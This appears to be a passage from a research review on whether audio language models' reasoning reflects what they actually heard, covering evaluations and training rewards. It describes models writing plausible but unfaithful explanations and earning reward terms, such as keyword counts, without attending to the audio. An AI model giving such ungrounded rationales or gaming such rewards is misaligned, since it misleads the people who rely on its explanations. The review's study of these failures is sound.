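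For what they call faithfulness, the researchers extracted each aspect, word or phoneme that a rationale mentioned and correlated the comment with the corresponding grade:

| Mentioned in the rationale | Cases | Correlation with the model's grades | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence accuracy | 1,826 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Sentence fluency | 1,940 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Sentence prosody | 1,905 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
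| A specific word | 256 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A specific phoneme | 173 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Comments on single words and phonemes were rare and unreliable, a serious limitation for learners who want to know what to practise. Parikh and colleagues caution that these scores are approximate because another language model extracted the mentions.

Neither column measures faithfulness in the sense of whether a rationale reflects what the model relied on. The first compares one output with another, and the second compares an output with a human judgement. A program given only the finished grades, and no audio, could write "accuracy is poor but fluency is good" and score almost perfectly in the first column. Low agreement is more informative, because a rationale that criticises a phoneme the model graded as excellent can hardly explain that grade.

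Researchers could test this directly by replacing a mispronounced "troops" with a good recording of the word, matched as closely as possible to the learner's voice. If the grade for "troops" rose and the criticism disappeared, both would depend on the sound. If the grade rose but the criticism stayed, the model would probably have based the criticism on the transcript, which it receives along with the audio.

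### Checking reasoning against the recording

Several 2026 evaluations test whether a model's reasoning is true of the recording. In *When Scaling Fails*, Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro describe each MMAR recording and then sort the sounds mentioned in a model's reasoning into categories. The categories below leave out sounds that were real but irrelevant.

| Model | Correct and useful | Invented or misidentified | Real but misused |
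|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 31.7% | 29.6% | 28.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 41.4% | 26.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 48.7% | 17.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.8% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 56.2% | 23.8% | 11.3% |
| MPAR² | 63.5% | 23.1% | 7.7% |

Mao and colleagues trained their model, MPAR², from Qwen2.5-Omni. It doubled the share of sounds in its reasoning that were correct and useful, mostly by using real sounds better. The share of invented sounds fell only from 29.6% to 23.1%.

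In the open models that Mao and colleagues examined in detail, longer reasoning contained a smaller share of correct sounds. They describe this as a decay in perception, in which the model perceives the recording less accurately as it writes. Hard questions may also produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Comparing short and long reasoning about the same question would separate the two explanations.

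Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge*, judged entries against reasoning written by people. For each MMAR question, a language model turned the human reasoning into five yes-or-no criteria, and another checked how many each entry met. One question asks for the depth of a well from the sound of a falling stone, and its criteria include noticing the splash and using the free-fall formula. The best single model scored 65.29%. The best agent, which could use more than 40 audio tools, scored 69.83%. *Audio-Mind* (2026) reports 59.6% for the newer Qwen3.5-Omni on the same measure and 66.5% for its own agent, which separates its work into stages that people can inspect.

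These scores measure the quality of the reasoning by human standards, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A model could estimate the depth of the well from the answer options and then write out the correct physics. Ma and colleagues also give zero to any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, to avoid rewarding invented reasoning. As a result, a faithful account of a mistake scores zero, though it may be the most useful explanation a developer could get.

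The ARIA study combines six automatic measures, such as how well the sounds named in the reasoning match the recording and how coherently the steps connect. The combined score correlated with human ratings at 0.67, but the raters judged how grounded and consistent the reasoning seemed, so their ratings too measure plausibility. The paper is also unclear about the size of its human study, giving it as 45 annotators and 450 examples in one place and 9 annotators and 90 examples in another.

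### Making a model commit to a prediction

A model's account of what it relied on is easier to test if it implies a prediction. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested such predictions in ten models that take text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave a model only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. The model classified the film's genre, then predicted what it would answer with both. The researchers then supplied the missing input and compared the model's new answer with its prediction.

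The models greatly underestimated its effect. For the films, the answer changed in 70.1% of cases in the median test, while the models typically predicted a change in no more than 9.6% of cases on any of the four tasks. The prompt accounts for some of this, because it mentioned that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Two of the models were also given alternative wordings, one without that hint. They then predicted more changes, but their answers usually still changed more often than they predicted.

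The same test would suit speech models. After a model explains that a speaker's trembling voice revealed fear, a researcher could ask what it would have answered without the recording, then remove the recording and repeat the original question. If the model predicts a different answer but still answers "fear", its claim about the voice is in doubt. Javadov and colleagues call this behavioural faithfulness because it compares a model's statements with its actions and does not reveal its internal computation.

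Removing the recording cannot isolate the effect of tone, because it removes the words too. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) kept the words fixed and changed how a synthetic voice spoke them, then asked models which of two replies suited the speaker. They also tested separately whether a model could name the emotion and whether it could choose the right reply when told the emotion in text. Some models did both correctly but still chose the wrong reply when they had only the audio. A correct remark about tone in a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the tone affected its answer.

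The single-sentence version of this test is hard for people too. Eight listeners had a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a model may fail an item only because the emotion was unclear. Listeners were right about 90% of the time on longer conversations in which the speaker became frustrated at a particular point.

### Training that rewards grounded reasoning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model tries each question several times and is rewarded for its better attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewarding only correct answers lets a model succeed without attending to the audio. Developers have therefore added rewards for the reasoning itself, but many of these do not take the audio into account either.

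CESAR, the method that Fan and colleagues introduced, uses this reward:

R = 5 × correct answer + format + consistency + keywords + brevity

The consistency term measures how many words the reasoning shares with the answer and the question. The keywords term counts signs of structured argument, logical connectives and audio vocabulary. For example, "First, consider the pitch. Because the timbre is bright, the instrument must be a violin" would earn keyword points whether the recording contained a violin or a drum. Only the term for correct answers depends on the recording, and a model can also earn it from the text.

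CESAR made reasoning more useful, but its results don't show that the reasoning describes what the model heard. The trained model scored 77.1% on MMAU with reasoning and 73.7% without, whereas reasoning lowered the accuracy of the original Qwen2.5-Omni. CESAR's reasoning also beat that of two other models in comparisons judged by GPT-4o Audio. The consistency and keyword terms added only 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, or 6 and 10 questions out of 1,000, which could be chance.

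StepFun's *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) addresses a related fault, in which models reason about a transcript or caption instead of the sound. For example, a model might call a song sad because its lyrics mention sadness, while ignoring the minor key. StepFun had its model generate several pieces of reasoning per question and kept those that were logical, reached the right answer and mentioned acoustic features. This teaches a model to mention the minor key, which is easier than detecting it. StepFun also gave a small reward for including any reasoning at all. Without that reward, the reasoning shrank to about half its length but accuracy on MMAU fell only from 77.7% to 76.5%, so much of the longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy.

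References to particular moments are easier to check. In *Listen First, Then Answer*, Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) first trained models to find when a phrase occurs in a recording, then rewarded reasoning that cites times. The reward depends on the number of citations and is highest for exactly one, but it does not depend on whether the times are right. The researchers checked the times separately, using a Whisper-based score that compares the explanation with the audio at those times.

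| Training | Accuracy on MMAU speech questions | Match with the audio | Agreement of reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reward for citing times | 74.2% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| With reward for citing times | 74.5% | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The two versions were almost equally accurate, but their reasoning matched the recording to very different degrees, so accuracy is a poor measure of grounding. The difference in matching may be somewhat inflated, because the version without the reward cited a time only about once in every two answers, which left fewer citations to score. Jeong and colleagues also found that their training increased attention to the audio, but attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses.

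Mao and colleagues' reward for MPAR² depends indirectly on the recording, because a language model compares the sounds mentioned in the reasoning with a written description of the audio. This penalises false statements, but a model can still earn the reward by guessing which sounds the question implies. Their evaluation also compares reasoning with written descriptions, so it favours a model trained on such comparisons.

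ATTEST, from Chaubey, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTEST*, comes closest to rewarding dependence on the sound. It trains models to write timed descriptions of long recordings, such as "10 to 14 seconds, dog barking". The researchers silence random stretches, have an earlier copy of the model describe the result, and penalise the model in training if its description of the intact recording is the same:

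penalty = overlap in time × similarity in meaning

If the silenced version still produces "10 to 14 seconds, dog barking", the penalty is 1 × 1 = 1. If it produces "12 to 16 seconds, an animal", the two descriptions share two of the six seconds they cover together. With a similarity of 0.6, the penalty is ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.2. When several descriptions fall in the silenced stretch, the penalty uses the closest match.

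The penalty can also apply to true descriptions. If the earlier copy outputs "person speaking" during the silence and a person really is speaking in the intact recording, the correct description is penalised because it was predictable. A separate reward for matching human-checked or other reference descriptions has to outweigh the penalty in such cases. Chaubey and colleagues report better descriptions with fewer invented sounds, but they applied the method to descriptions, not to the reasons a model gives for its answers.

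The training could be adapted to test the reasons a model gives for its answers. When a model attributes its answer to a tremor in the voice at a certain moment, the training program could smooth out the tremor and ask again. The model would lose reward if its reasoning still mentioned the tremor. To test whether the answer depends on that reasoning, the program would also have to check whether removing the tremor made the original answer less probable.
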